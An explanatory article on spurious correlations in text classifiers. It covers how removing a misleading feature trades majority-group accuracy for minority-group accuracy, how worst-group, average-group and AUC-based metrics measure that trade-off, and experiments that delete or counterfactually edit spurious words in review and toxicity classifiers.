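# The trade-off between majority-group and minority-group accuracy when removing spurious correlations from text classifiers

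## Spurious correlations, groups and what it means to remove a feature

A text classifier assigns a piece of text one label from a fixed list, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review. Text classifiers often learn spurious correlations, which are associations between a feature of the text and the label that hold in the training data but are not a reliable basis for choosing the label. The feature is usually the presence of a word or phrase. A classifier may learn that reviews containing "8/10" are positive, or that online comments containing "gay" are toxic, and then make errors on texts where the association fails. Methods that make a classifier ignore such a feature usually raise its accuracy on those texts, but often lower its accuracy on the more numerous texts where the association holds.

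### Why standard training uses any word that predicts the label

Many of the classifiers in this literature build on a pre-trained language model such as BERT. The model turns a text into a fixed-length list of numbers, as Zhou and Zhu (2024), in *Fighting Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via a Causal Learning Perspective*, explain, and a last layer computes the label from those numbers. To train the classifier, developers collect texts that already have labels and adjust the model's parameters to make its average error on them as small as possible. This is standard training, which researchers call empirical risk minimisation (ERM). It minimises

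(1/N) · Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

where N is the number of training texts, xᵢ is one of them, yᵢ is its label, f(xᵢ) is the classifier's output, and ℓ is a penalty that grows as the output moves away from the right label.

The formula does not distinguish good reasons for a prediction from bad ones. If a word helps to predict the label, using it lowers the average, so training pushes the classifier towards using it. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) gives an extreme case, in which the experimenters filtered restaurant reviews so that every positive review mentioned the ambiance and no negative one did. The model learned to predict "positive" whenever "ambiance" appeared, and none of its 4,038 training reviews was a counterexample. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) adds that neither scaling a model up nor naive further training easily resolves the problem.

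A classifier can use a spurious feature even when the legitimate features alone would allow 100 percent accuracy. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved this for a simplified case, a linear classifier trained to leave the widest possible gap between two classes. If the spurious feature agrees with the label on the examples nearest the boundary, the classifier gives it some weight because doing so widens the gap.

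In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) compared models of different sizes in simulations and on two image datasets. Larger models made fewer errors on average but more errors on the exceptions to a spurious correlation, even though training gave those exceptions extra weight. They suggest that a very large model can fit every training example, so it can rely on the spurious feature and memorise the few exceptions. When they made exceptions as common as the examples that fit the correlation in their simulated data, larger models no longer did worse on the exceptions.

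### The four groups

A group is the set of all texts that share one combination of label and feature value. For example, if the label is whether a film review is positive and the feature is whether it contains "8/10", the reviews fall into four groups.

| | Contains "8/10" | Does not contain "8/10" |
|---|---|---|
| Positive review | 450 (majority group) | 50 (minority group) |
| Negative review | 50 (minority group) | 450 (majority group) |

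The feature predicts the right label in a majority group and the wrong label in a minority group. (If the label y and the feature a both take the values +1 and −1, majority groups have a = y and minority groups have a = −y.) A classifier that used only "8/10" would be right on 900 of these 1,000 reviews. That figure is realistic, as Bansal and Sharma (2023), in *Controlling Learned Effects to Reduce Spurious Correlations in Text Classifiers*, prepared a set of IMDB film reviews in which a token standing for a high rating (7, 8 or 9) predicts the sentiment with 90 percent accuracy.

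An example belongs to a majority group when its feature agrees with its label, regardless of whether its writer belongs to a majority population. If the word "gay" is correlated with the label "toxic" in the training data, an abusive comment containing the word belongs to a majority group whoever wrote it, and a friendly comment about a gay couple's wedding belongs to a minority group. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) uses CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, to study hair colour. The smallest group in that dataset is blond men, with 1,387 of the 162,770 training pictures.

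A minority group can be larger than a majority group. In CivilComments, a dataset of online comments labelled for toxicity, the word "kill" occurs in about 3 percent of comments, so most toxic comments do not contain it. These comments still count as a minority group with respect to "kill", because the absence of the word is correlated with the label "non-toxic".

Standard training minimizes the average error over all texts, so a classifier can reach a low error while failing badly on a small group. The classifier that looks only at "8/10" is wrong on 10 percent of texts overall and on every text in both minority groups. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026), which applies the same grouping to AI agents that choose between tools, makes this point about average risk in general. Trained classifiers are rarely so extreme, but they too can be much less accurate in some groups than on average. Sagawa, Hashimoto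 and colleagues trained BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In the training data for this task, words such as "never" and "nothing" are correlated with contradiction. BERT was right on 82.5 percent of test pairs on average and on 65.7 percent in the worst of six groups.

### How one feature can both mislead and help

So far the feature looks like a plain nuisance. Bansal and Sharma object that it often is not, and two invented reviews show why:

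> "I gave the first film 8/10. The sequel is dull, badly acted and an hour too long."

> "Hardly anyone speaks, the plot goes nowhere, and I walked home unsure what I had seen. 8/10."

The first review is clearly negative, but a classifier that relies on the rating will misclassify it. The second is ambiguous until the last line, where the rating makes the sentiment clear. A classifier without access to the rating does better on the first review but has to guess on the second.

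The invented counts illustrate how much this guessing can reduce accuracy. Suppose that 200 of the 1,000 reviews are ambiguous without the rating, and that the rating is right for 180 of them, the same share as elsewhere. An ideal classifier reads the 800 clear reviews correctly and uses the rating only for the rest. It gets 980 reviews right, made up of all 900 in the majority group and 80 of the 100 in the minority group. Without the rating, it has to guess at random on the 200 ambiguous reviews. On average, it then gets 90 minority-group reviews right, 10 more than before, but only 810 majority-group reviews, 90 fewer.

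But standard training does not reliably produce that ideal classifier. At the other extreme, a classifier that follows the rating everywhere gets 900 majority-group reviews right and no minority-group ones. The coin-tossing classifier also gets 900 reviews right in total, but 90 of them are in the minority groups. The accuracy lost by removing a feature therefore depends heavily on how much the original classifier over-used the feature, as well as on how much useful information the feature carried.

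### Which correlations deserve the name

There is some disagreement about what makes a correlation spurious. *UNMASK* (2026) uses a purely statistical definition, in which a feature and a label form a spurious pair whenever knowing the feature changes the probability of the label, so that P(label | feature) differs from P(label). This definition is easy to check but broad. In the sentence "the pizza was amazing", both "pizza" and "amazing" may qualify. *UNMASK* also distinguishes the correlations present in the data from those a trained model uses, which may be only some of them.

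Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, argues that "pizza" and "amazing" differ in ways that co-occurrence counts cannot reveal. Swapping "pizza" for "movie" leaves the sentiment unchanged, while swapping "amazing" for "greasy" reverses it. It is also easier to imagine reviewers who dislike pizza than reviewers who use "amazing" as a complaint. In Eisenstein's toy model of pizza and sushi reviews, a number α between −1 and 1 sets the link between food and sentiment, and a share (1 + α)/2 of pizza reviews are positive. With α = 0.8, 90 percent of pizza reviews are positive. Among customers with the opposite taste, α = −0.8 and the share is 10 percent, so a classifier that had learned to treat "pizza" as a positive sign would now be wrong about as often as it used to be right. Eisenstein concludes that we need knowledge of the subject matter to tell which correlations are a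 threat. That seems correct, and it means that someone has to make this judgement before any debiasing starts.

*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) expresses this judgement as two probabilities. The probability of necessity is the chance that replacing the feature with something else that fits would change a text's label. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature to a text with a different label would produce the label in question. A director's name in a film review scores low on both, and Joshi and colleagues call such features irrelevant. Negation words score high on necessity and low on sufficiency, because a reader needs the "not" to judge "the differential will not grow", but "not" alone does little to determine the label. The rating "8/10" falls somewhere in between, since changing it would alter a reader's verdict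 on the ambiguous review above but not on the clear one.

### Three operations called "removing", and invariance

Debiasing is any change to the data, the training or the model that aims to reduce a classifier's reliance on a spurious correlation. Researchers speak of "removing" a feature for at least three different operations:

- They delete the feature from the input, so that the classifier never sees "8/10" at all.
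- They break its correlation with the label in the training data, for instance by dropping reviews until "8/10" is as common in negative ones as in positive ones.
- They leave the texts as they are and add a penalty to the training loss that grows with the model's dependence on the feature.

These need not lead to the same classifier. Only deletion guarantees that the word itself cannot affect the prediction. Joshi and colleagues tested the effect of balanced data on sentence pairs, with the same kind of judgement as in the BERT experiment. When the feature was irrelevant, a "!!" added to the end of a sentence, a model trained on balanced pairs with the marks did about as well on pairs without them. They also tested the share of words that two sentences have in common, which does bear on the answer. A model trained on balanced high-overlap pairs did poorly on low-overlap pairs, even though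 overlap and label were uncorrelated in its training data.

Many of these methods aim for invariance, meaning that the prediction stays the same when only the feature changes. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) writes this as f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)), where X(z) is the text as it would have been with the feature set to z. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) describes testing for invariance by editing something that should not matter and checking whether the prediction changes. Training for it directly would require edited copies of the texts, which are often hard to produce. Veitch and colleagues therefore substitute statistical conditions that can be estimated from ordinary data, such as requiring the prediction to be independent of the feature, either across all texts or only among texts with the same label.

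In the invented table, a perfect classifier calls 90 percent of the "8/10" reviews positive and 10 percent of the others, so it violates plain independence, and a penalty for that violation would push it into errors. It satisfies independence within each label, so enforcing that condition would not reduce its accuracy. Which condition follows from invariance depends on how the data arose, for example on whether the writer's opinion shaped the text or readers derived the label from the text. Veitch and colleagues warn that the wrong penalty may discard more information than necessary. Even the right penalty does not guarantee invariance, since a classifier can meet either condition across a whole dataset and still change its prediction on individual texts when the feature changes.

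### Four causes of lost accuracy

When accuracy falls after debiasing, there are four possible causes, and more than one may be at work.

1. The feature carries real information about the label, so a classifier without it has to guess wherever the rest of the text is unclear.
2. Removal damages other information, because the model stores the feature together with things it needs for the task.
3. Balancing the groups throws training data away, and a classifier's expected error normally falls as its data grow.
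4. The model generalises differently without the feature, and Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, show that this can raise its error even if the feature added no information and its removal damaged nothing else.

Even a perfect removal method would lose information, and the loss can be large. In *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) argue that a dataset balanced so thoroughly that no single word predicted the label might lose much of its common sense and world knowledge.

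One particular method of balancing the groups discards data. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022) describes it as cutting every group down to the size of the smallest, which would leave 200 of the 1,000 invented reviews. The method is popular because better balance often helps the group where a classifier does worst more than the lost data hurts it.

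Damage to other information is the hardest cause to detect from outside the model, because it lowers accuracy just as losing a useful feature does. When Joshi and colleagues erased word overlap from a model's internal representation of sentence pairs, accuracy fell sharply in the worst-affected group, while erasing the irrelevant "!!" barely changed it. The contrast suggests that word overlap mattered, but accuracy can also drop when a classifier never used the erased feature. Kumar and colleagues applied the same kind of erasure to a classifier that did not use the unwanted feature at all, and it either began to use the feature or became less accurate at its task. When the correlation between feature and label was strong enough, the erasure went on to destroy everything the classifier needed, leaving its predictions no better than random guesses.

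## How the trade-off is measured

Whether debiasing improves a classifier depends on how much weight each group gets, and researchers in this field use three different weightings.

### Overall, average-group and worst-group accuracy

Let A(g) be the share of test texts in group g that the classifier labels correctly, and let p(g) be the share of all test texts that belong to the group. With k groups, the three measures are:

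- overall accuracy = Σ p(g) · A(g)
- average-group accuracy = (1/k) · Σ A(g)
- worst-group accuracy = the smallest A(g)

Overall accuracy weights every text equally, so a group with 1 percent of the texts can change it by at most one percentage point. Average-group accuracy weights every group equally, so it equals the accuracy the classifier would have on a test set with groups of the same size. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the group where the classifier does worst, which may be a different group after debiasing.

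The weighting can greatly change the measured accuracy. In a scenario from *Performance metrics in machine learning* (2026), ten participants contribute very unequal numbers of data segments. Accuracy is 85.7 percent over all segments, but the mean of the participants' accuracies is 69.1 percent, because three participants with many segments contribute most to the pooled figure.

The names of the measures vary between papers. "Average accuracy" often means overall accuracy. In *Re-evaluating Group Robustness via Adaptive Class-Specific Scaling*, Seo and Han (2024) call average-group accuracy "unbiased accuracy", while in *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) call it "adjusted accuracy". Papers can also define the groups differently. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) note that researchers use two versions of CivilComments,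 one that merges all identity mentions into a single feature and one that keeps them separate. Worst-group accuracies from the two versions are not comparable.

### The break-even share

Suppose 900 of 1,000 comments belong to majority groups and 100 to minority groups. For simplicity, the table combines the majority groups into one group and the minority groups into another.

| | Standard classifier | Debiased classifier | Change in points |
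|---|---|---|---|
| Majority (900 comments) | 95% | 90% | −5 |
| Minority (100 comments) | 40% | 70% | +30 |
| Overall accuracy | 89.5% | 88.0% | −1.5 |
| Average-group accuracy | 67.5% | 80.0% | +12.5 |
| Worst-group accuracy | 40% | 70% | +30 |

The change in overall accuracy is the sum of the changes in the groups, each weighted by the group's size:

Δ(overall) = Σ p(g) · ΔA(g)

Write m for the minority share, G for the gain on minority texts and L for the loss on majority texts. Then Δ(overall) = m · G − (1 − m) · L, which here is 0.1 × 30 − 0.9 × 5 = −1.5 points. The two classifiers have equal overall accuracy when the two terms cancel, which happens at

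m* = L / (L + G)

This is the break-even share, which in the example is 5/35, or about 14 percent. Debiasing lowers overall accuracy when minority texts make up less than this share of comments, and raises it when they make up more. With two groups, average-group accuracy is equivalent to setting m at 50 percent, so debiasing raises it whenever the gain is larger than the loss.

Khani and Liang trained a classifier to name the left digit in pairs of handwritten digits, where the right digit matched the left in 90 percent of pairs. Removing the right digit lowered accuracy from 96.6 to 94.8 percent on matching pairs and raised it from 53.4 to 64.1 percent on the others. The break-even share is therefore 1.8/(1.8 + 10.7), or about 14 percent, close to the result from the invented numbers. Only 10 percent of pairs were mismatched, which is below that share, and overall accuracy fell from 92.7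 to 92.1 percent.

Another experiment used a classifier trained to detect lipstick in celebrity photographs, with earrings as the spurious feature. Removing that feature lowered accuracy by 5.1 points on the majority groups taken together and raised it by 7.7 points on the minority groups. Overall accuracy would therefore stay the same if the minority share were 40 percent. The actual share was 32 percent, and overall accuracy fell by one point. The overall loss was similar for the digits, but there removal would start to improve overall accuracy at a much lower minority share than for the photographs.

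The calculation assumes that accuracy within each group stays fixed while the groups' shares change. That is reasonable if the same classifier meets a new mix of texts, but not if its developers retrain it on that mix. The calculation also treats all errors as equally bad. If an error on a minority text is c times as bad as one on a majority text, the break-even share becomes L / (L + c · G). In the invented example, any c above 1.5 would justify debiasing at the actual share of 10 percent.

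### Gaps, rankings and altered features

All texts in a group have the same label, so each group's accuracy is either a true-positive rate or a true-negative rate. For comments that contain "gay", accuracy on the toxic ones is the true-positive rate and accuracy on the non-toxic ones is the true-negative rate. Khani and Liang compute both rates for 17 identity terms and report the largest gap between any two terms. This gap can shrink even when accuracy falls. If one classifier has a true-negative rate of 95 percent for "straight" and 75 percent for "gay", and another has 70 percent for both, the second has no gap but is less accurate on both terms. The largest gap also depends on only two of the 17 terms.

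Such gaps depend on a threshold as well. Many toxicity classifiers output a score, and someone has to decide above which score a comment counts as toxic. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, avoid that choice by using the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen toxic comment scores higher than a randomly chosen non-toxic one. For each identity they compute three versions:

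- Subgroup AUC compares toxic and non-toxic comments that all mention the identity.
- BPSN AUC ("background positive, subgroup negative") compares toxic comments that do not mention it with non-toxic comments that do. A low value points to false alarms.
- BNSP AUC ("background negative, subgroup positive") compares non-toxic comments that do not mention it with toxic comments that do. A low value points to missed toxicity.

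Borkan and colleagues applied these measures to two versions of Perspective API, a public toxicity classifier, using simple template sentences. For "homosexual", the older version had a subgroup AUC of 0.98 but a BPSN AUC of 0.43. Among sentences containing the word, it almost always scored toxic ones above harmless ones, but more than half the time it scored a harmless sentence with the word above a toxic sentence without it. The newer version, which its developers had trained to reduce this bias, had a BPSN AUC of 0.91.

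An AUC changes only when the order of scores changes. If a classifier adds a little to the score of every comment in a subgroup, and toxic comments still score higher than harmless ones, all three AUCs stay close to 1. To detect such shifts, Borkan and colleagues add the average equality gap, which compares the scores of comments with the same label inside and outside the subgroup. It runs from −0.5 to 0.5, and at 0 neither group tends to score higher. For harmless sentences with "homosexual", the gap fell only from 0.5 to 0.45 between the two versions, so these sentences still outscored other harmless sentences about 95 percent of the time. The gap does not detect scores that are more spread out in the subgroup but have the same centre. None of these measures gives the number of errors at the threshold a moderator uses.

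Robust accuracy measures reliance on the feature more directly. It counts a text as correct only if the classifier labels it correctly for every value of the feature. Khani and Liang define the corresponding error as

E[ max over s′ of ℓ(y, M(z, s′)) ]

where y is the label, z is the text without the feature, s′ runs over the feature's possible values and M is the classifier. On the digit pairs, the classifier that used the feature had an accuracy of 92.7 percent but a robust accuracy of 47.3 percent. For the classifier without the feature the two figures are the same, since nothing it uses can change.

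That favors the model without the feature. Khani and Liang proved that, for their linear model, the version without the feature always has lower robust error, even when its ordinary error is higher. Robust accuracy also assumes that changing the feature doesn't change the correct label. This is doubtful for the ambiguous film review in which "8/10" was the only clear sign of the writer's opinion.

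Editing a feature can also introduce other changes, which an experimenter has to rule out. Mansouri (2026), in *Fisher-Glass Learning*, did so for Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs in which the background is correlated with the type of bird. Mansouri placed cut-out waterbirds on new backgrounds of either the same or the opposite type. For waterbirds photographed over water, accuracy was 92.0 percent on the original pictures, 93.2 percent with a new water background and 40.6 percent with a land background. A new water background did not lower accuracy, so the drop came from the type of background. Accuracy on the original pictures did not reveal this reliance on the background.

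Another common test uses data in which the correlation is reversed, as when the pizza-lovers in Eisenstein's example are replaced by customers with the opposite taste. If each group still contains the same kind of text, the reversal changes only the groups' shares in the weighted sum. With 900 minority comments and 100 majority comments, the standard classifier in the invented example would score 45.5 percent and the debiased one 72.0 percent. The debiased classifier's 26.5-point advantage comes from the same group accuracies as its 1.5-point loss, and it depends on a mix of texts that may never occur in use.

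Precision, the share of comments labelled toxic that really are toxic, can fall while worst-group accuracy rises. For example, a classifier given 100 toxic and 900 non-toxic comments might catch 60 of the toxic ones and wrongly flag 18 others, for a precision of 77 percent. If an adjustment makes it catch 80 but wrongly flag 72, its precision falls to 53 percent. Worst-group accuracy, if the two labels are the only groups, rises from 60 to 80 percent. Yang and colleagues observed this conflict after training more than 10,000 models with 20 methods on 12 datasets. On the datasets they plot, models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have higher average-group accuracy but lower worst-case precision.

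### Small groups

Minority groups are often small, so accuracies measured on them are imprecise. For a classifier that is right about half the time on n texts, the 95 percent margin of error is roughly 1.96 · √(0.25/n), or about 12 percentage points for 63 texts.

Some published comparisons include groups of this size. Bansal and Sharma tested on 1,328 film reviews, and their accuracies for negative reviews with a high rating all match multiples of 1/189, as expected from averaging three training runs tested on 63 such reviews. They report standard errors across the three runs. If all the runs were tested on the same reviews, those errors reflect random variation in training but not in the choice of test reviews.

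The margin shrinks only with the square root of the group's size, so cutting it from 12 points to 3 takes about 1,000 texts. The formula also fails at the extremes, since a classifier that is wrong on all 63 texts would get a margin of zero. *meval* (2025), a toolbox for comparing a model's performance across subgroups, uses Wilson intervals instead, which would put that classifier's accuracy between 0 and about 6 percent. Uncertainty is greater still when texts come in clusters, such as many comments by one author. In the scenario with ten participants, treating all segments as independent gave an interval from 82.9 to 88.1 percent, while allowing for clustering gave one from 67.7 to 91.6 percent.

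Testing two classifiers on the same texts usually measures the difference in their accuracy more precisely than their separate margins of error suggest, because some texts are hard for both. Even so, a small error in the measured difference can shift the break-even share enough to change the conclusion. If the true majority loss in the invented example were 3 points instead of 5, the break-even share would be 9 percent, and debiasing would slightly raise overall accuracy at the actual share of 10 percent.

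Measured worst-group accuracy also tends to be too low, because it is the lowest of several noisy figures. If a classifier's true accuracy is 80 percent in each of 16 separate groups of 63 texts, each measured accuracy has a standard error of 5 points, and the lowest of the 16 will average about 71 percent. The bias is small when one group is far below the rest, since that group will nearly always come out lowest. It is largest when the groups are about equally accurate, which is the aim of debiasing, so a comparison can understate the gain from debiasing.

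Dividing the data into finer groups makes this problem worse. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) examines a diabetes dataset in which almost half of the groups formed by combining attributes had fewer than 25 members. When *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* (2023) scored methods on 72 groups of CivilComments instead of the usual 16, every method's worst-group accuracy fell. The drop may partly reflect real failures on comments that mention two identities and partly result from taking the minimum over more and smaller groups.

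Remedies for noisy group estimates have drawbacks. Using the overall mean as the estimate for every group reduces the noise, but *SureMap* (2024) notes that this is biased unless all groups have the same accuracy, which is in doubt here. *meval* lets users set a minimum group size. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (2022) argues that leaving out small groups may further marginalise already marginalised people.

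### Choosing which model to report

Training produces a series of models, and researchers pick one by its performance on validation data, which are labelled texts kept apart for this purpose. The selection criterion can change the result as much as the debiasing method does. Yang and colleagues tested several criteria on six datasets, comparing the model each one picked with the model that had the best worst-group accuracy. Picking the model with the highest overall accuracy gave a worst-group accuracy 15.0 points below the best on average, with gaps from 1.9 points on a set of cat and dog pictures to 30.9 on a set of chest X-rays.

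Selecting a classifier by worst-class accuracy, the lowest accuracy for any one label, needs no information about groups and lowered accuracy by only 1.8 points on average. If a study selects its standard classifier by overall accuracy and its debiased classifier by worst-group accuracy, part of the difference between them comes from the different selection criteria.

### Why single points mislead

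A trained model's overall and worst-group accuracy depend on how its scores are converted into labels. Seo and Han multiply the model's score for each label by a constant and choose the label with the highest product. With two labels, this is the same as moving the threshold. If p is the predicted probability that a comment is toxic, and s is the factor on the toxic score, the classifier labels the comment toxic when s · p > 1 − p, or equivalently when p > 1/(1 + s). A factor of 1 gives the usual threshold of 0.5, and a factor of 3 lowers it to 0.25. Varying the factor produces a curve of overall accuracy against worst-group accuracy without retraining the model.

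Scaling can move a classifier far along the curve. In the task of recognising blond hair in celebrity photographs, it raised the worst-group accuracy of Seo and Han's standard classifier from 34.5 to 82.8 percent. Group DRO, a debiasing method that focuses training on the group with the highest loss, reached 88.4 percent without scaling and 89.7 percent with it. Most of its apparent advantage over standard training therefore came from the classifiers' different positions on the curve. Scaling also narrowed the difference considerably on CivilComments.

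Seo and Han tuned the scaling factors separately for each measure, so the scaled classifier's 82.8 percent worst-group accuracy and 95.8 percent overall accuracy may come from different settings. They also chose the factors on validation data with group labels. With only 1 percent of that data, worst-group accuracy after scaling still averaged 79.2 percent, but its standard deviation across runs rose from 3.3 to 10.3 points.

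Scaling does not make a classifier rely less on the spurious feature. The two minority groups have opposite labels, so lowering the threshold for "toxic" helps the toxic group and hurts the non-toxic one. A single threshold for all texts therefore cannot improve both. Seo and Han's second method avoids this problem by sorting examples into clusters with similar internal representations and choosing scaling factors for each cluster. On Waterbirds, uniform scaling raised the standard classifier's worst-group accuracy from 76.3 to 81.6 percent, and scaling by cluster raised it to 89.3 percent.

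To compare whole curves, Seo and Han propose robust coverage. For every floor c on overall accuracy, they find the best worst-group accuracy that some scaling s achieves without falling below the floor, and then average over all floors:

coverage = ∫₀¹ max over s { worst-group accuracy(s) : overall accuracy(s) ≥ c } dc

This reversed one of the rankings on the hair-colour task. A method called JTT, which trains a second classifier with extra weight on the first one's errors, had a worst-group accuracy of 75.1 percent before scaling, more than twice that of standard training. Its coverage was 77.3, against 83.0 for standard training. But at least four fifths of the area that coverage measures comes from floors below 80 percent overall accuracy, which few users would accept, so two methods can differ clearly in the useful range and have nearly the same coverage. For a practical decision, it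 is more informative to fix the lowest acceptable overall accuracy and compare worst-group accuracies there.

Varying how a classifier is trained can produce similar curves. Chen, Berrett and colleagues (2026), in *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets*, minimise (1 − ε) times the average loss plus ε times the worst loss within a bounded region that holds most of the data, so each ε between 0 and 1 sets a different balance. The make-up of the data also affects the balance. Hill and colleagues retrained only the last layer of standard classifiers on held-out data. Worst-group accuracy improved drastically when the held-out data had better group balance than the original training data, but did not improve when the balance was the same.

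## Deleting misleading words from review and comment classifiers

The name "Spielberg" predicts a positive film review because many of Steven Spielberg's films get good reviews, but the name expresses no praise. A classifier that relies on it may therefore label a negative review of a Spielberg film as positive. In *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, Wang and Culotta (2020) developed a way to find such words and deleted them from simple classifiers. They made an early direct measurement of the trade-off in text by measuring performance separately on sentences where the words had helped and sentences where they had misled the classifiers.

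### Telling spurious words from genuine ones

Wang and Culotta began with a bag-of-words logistic regression, which ignores word order and gives every word a coefficient. It adds up the coefficients of the words in a sentence and turns the sum z into the probability that the sentence is positive, 1/(1 + e^(−z)). On film reviews, the words with large coefficients included "masterpiece" and "boring", but also "spielberg", "animated", "heavy" and "seagal" (Steven Seagal, an actor known for martial-arts films). "Seagal" counted more heavily against a film than "failure" did, so the size of a coefficient does not show whether a word is spurious.

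They call a word genuine if people would expect it to help decide the label when everything else stays the same. Testing this directly would mean replacing the word in many sentences and asking people to label the results. Wang and Culotta instead looked for comparisons that already existed in the data, a technique known as matching. For each sentence containing a word w, they took the five words on either side of it and used BERT to represent this context as numbers. They then searched for the most similar context around a different word, in a sentence without w, and compared the two labels. The average difference estimates the word's effect:

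τ(w) = (1/N) · Σ (y_s − y_s*)

Here N is the number of sentences that contain w, y_s is the label of one such sentence s (+1 or −1), and y_s* is the label of its closest match. For example, "it's refreshing to see a movie that" comes from a positive sentence and its closest match, "it's rare to see a movie that", comes from a negative one, so the pair adds 2 to the sum for "refreshing". The closest match for "under the direction of spielberg" is "under the direction of kevin". Both come from positive sentences, so the pair adds nothing to the sum for "spielberg".

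Matching works poorly when the data contain no similar sentence. Wang and Culotta therefore trained a second logistic regression, the word classifier, to combine τ with other clues, such as the similarity of the matches and the word's original coefficient. Two people labelled its training words as spurious or genuine and agreed on about 96 percent of them. For film reviews, the average similarity of the matches had a larger coefficient in the word classifier (1.3) than τ (0.8), and closer matches made the classifier more likely to label a word genuine. This may be because words of praise or complaint often appear in stock phrases.

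| | Film reviews | Kindle reviews | Toxic comments | Toxic tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texts (mostly single sentences) | 10,662 | 20,232 | 15,216 | 6,774 |
| Words with large coefficients | 366 | 270 | 329 | 341 |
| Labelled spurious / genuine | 90 / 174 | 119 / 100 | 40 / 73 | 72 / 45 |
| AUC, trained on words from the same dataset | 0.776 | 0.657 | 0.823 | 0.686 |
| AUC, trained on words from the other dataset for the task | 0.741 | 0.699 | 0.726 | 0.744 |

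The AUC measures how well the word classifier ranks spurious words above genuine ones, and 0.5 is chance. The scores are moderate, but the task is hard because every candidate word strongly predicts the label. A word classifier trained on one dataset also worked on the other for the same task, though performance dropped most on toxic comments. A developer could therefore label words once and reuse the labels, with some loss of precision.

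### How deletion affected each group

Wang and Culotta then deleted words from the sentence classifiers, starting with those most likely to be spurious. Their minority group includes negative sentences with "spielberg" and positive ones with "seagal". Sentences without any of the selected words belong to neither group, unlike in the four-group table for "8/10".

On both review datasets, deleting spurious words lowered the majority group's AUC by about 20 points and raised the minority group's by up to 20 points on film reviews and up to 30 on Kindle reviews. AUC levelled off once enough spurious words were gone. On film reviews, deleting words in the predicted order worked much better than deleting strong words at random. For toxicity, Wang and Culotta measured accuracy instead. Minority-group accuracy rose by up to 20 points on comments and up to 30 on tweets.

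When they pooled the two groups of reviews, performance fell gradually as they deleted more words. They explain that the majority group's loss outweighed the minority group's gain because the majority group was larger. The break-even formula does not apply exactly, because a pooled AUC is not a weighted average of the groups' AUCs. It is calculated from every pair of a positive and a negative sentence, including pairs from different groups. If minority sentences made up 30 percent of each class, 49 percent of the pairs would be within the majority group and only 9 percent within the minority group. A pooled AUC can therefore give a small minority group even less weight than overall accuracy does.

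A cruder alternative is to keep only words from a published list of positive and negative terms. Wang and Culotta tried this with a list of about 7,800 words, and it scored roughly 5 to 20 points lower than their own deletion methods. The list lacked field-specific terms, such as "typo" in reviews of e-books. It also could not handle words like "joke", which can be praise or an insult depending on the context.

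### Limits of the experiment

Wang and Culotta sampled the same number of sentences for each selected word, regardless of how often it occurs in practice, so a rare name counts as much as a common adjective in the test groups. The pooled set also excludes sentences without any of these words, where deletion should matter less. The drop in accuracy on the pooled set is good evidence that the majority's loss can outweigh the minority's gain, but it does not show how much accuracy would change on ordinary reviews.

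The toxicity results are harder to interpret because Wang and Culotta considered only words that predict toxicity. Their minority test sets therefore contain only non-toxic sentences, and a classifier that labelled everything non-toxic would score 100 percent on them. Deleting words that the classifier associates with toxicity tends to lower toxicity scores, whether the words are spurious or genuine. Some of the gain of 20 to 30 points may therefore come from a general shift towards "non-toxic", similar to the effect of raising the decision threshold. The review results avoid this problem because each group contains both labels.

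Some of the deleted words were also genuine. The word classifier ranked "parasites" among the most spurious words in toxic comments and "benefits" among the most spurious in Kindle reviews, but the human annotators disagreed with both. Wang and Culotta found that such mistakes often involved words too rare to have good matches. Deleting a genuine word removes legitimate evidence, so part of the majority group's loss in accuracy may come from poor detection. The rest may come from deleting spurious words that carry real information, since even "spielberg" helps somewhat to predict whether a reviewer liked the film.

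The experiments also used bag-of-words classifiers on single sentences. Deleting a word from a single sentence leaves few other clues, and a bag-of-words model cannot use word order to compensate. Accuracy could drop less with a neural classifier applied to whole reviews.

### Adding edited reviews instead of deleting words

In a follow-up, *Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via Automatically Generated Counterfactuals* (2020), Wang and Culotta used matching to find genuine words instead. They replaced these words with antonyms, reversed the label, and added the edited texts to the training data. For example, they changed "boring" to "interesting" in "This was a free book that sounded boring to me" and labeled the new sentence positive. The word "free" now appeared with both labels, and its coefficient shrank from −1.41 to −0.92 without anyone having to identify it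 as spurious.

The classifiers were tested on original reviews and on versions that people had edited just enough to reverse the sentiment. The table gives accuracy on full-length film reviews.

| Training data | Original reviews | Rewritten reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Original reviews only | 81.6% | 61.5% |
| Plus automatic edits, words found by matching | 74.2% | 74.4% |
| Plus automatic edits, 282 words chosen by people | 77.3% | 85.7% |
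| Plus reviews rewritten by people | 81.8% | 86.9% |

Wang and Culotta attribute the lower accuracy on original reviews to the classifier relying less on correlations that still hold there, which they call a potential trade-off. That explanation is incomplete, because human rewriting (last row) produced the largest gain on rewritten reviews and no loss on the originals. Some of the loss from automatic editing therefore probably came from bad edits. Replacing a few words with antonyms may not reverse the sentiment of a long review, which would make its new label wrong.

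The loss in accuracy on original texts also depended on the number of words replaced. On Kindle sentences, replacing the words found by matching lowered accuracy by 2.2 points on original texts and raised it by 11.0 points on rewritten ones. Replacing words from a longer list of 264 chosen by people lowered accuracy by 13.6 points on original texts and raised it by 20.6 points on rewritten ones.

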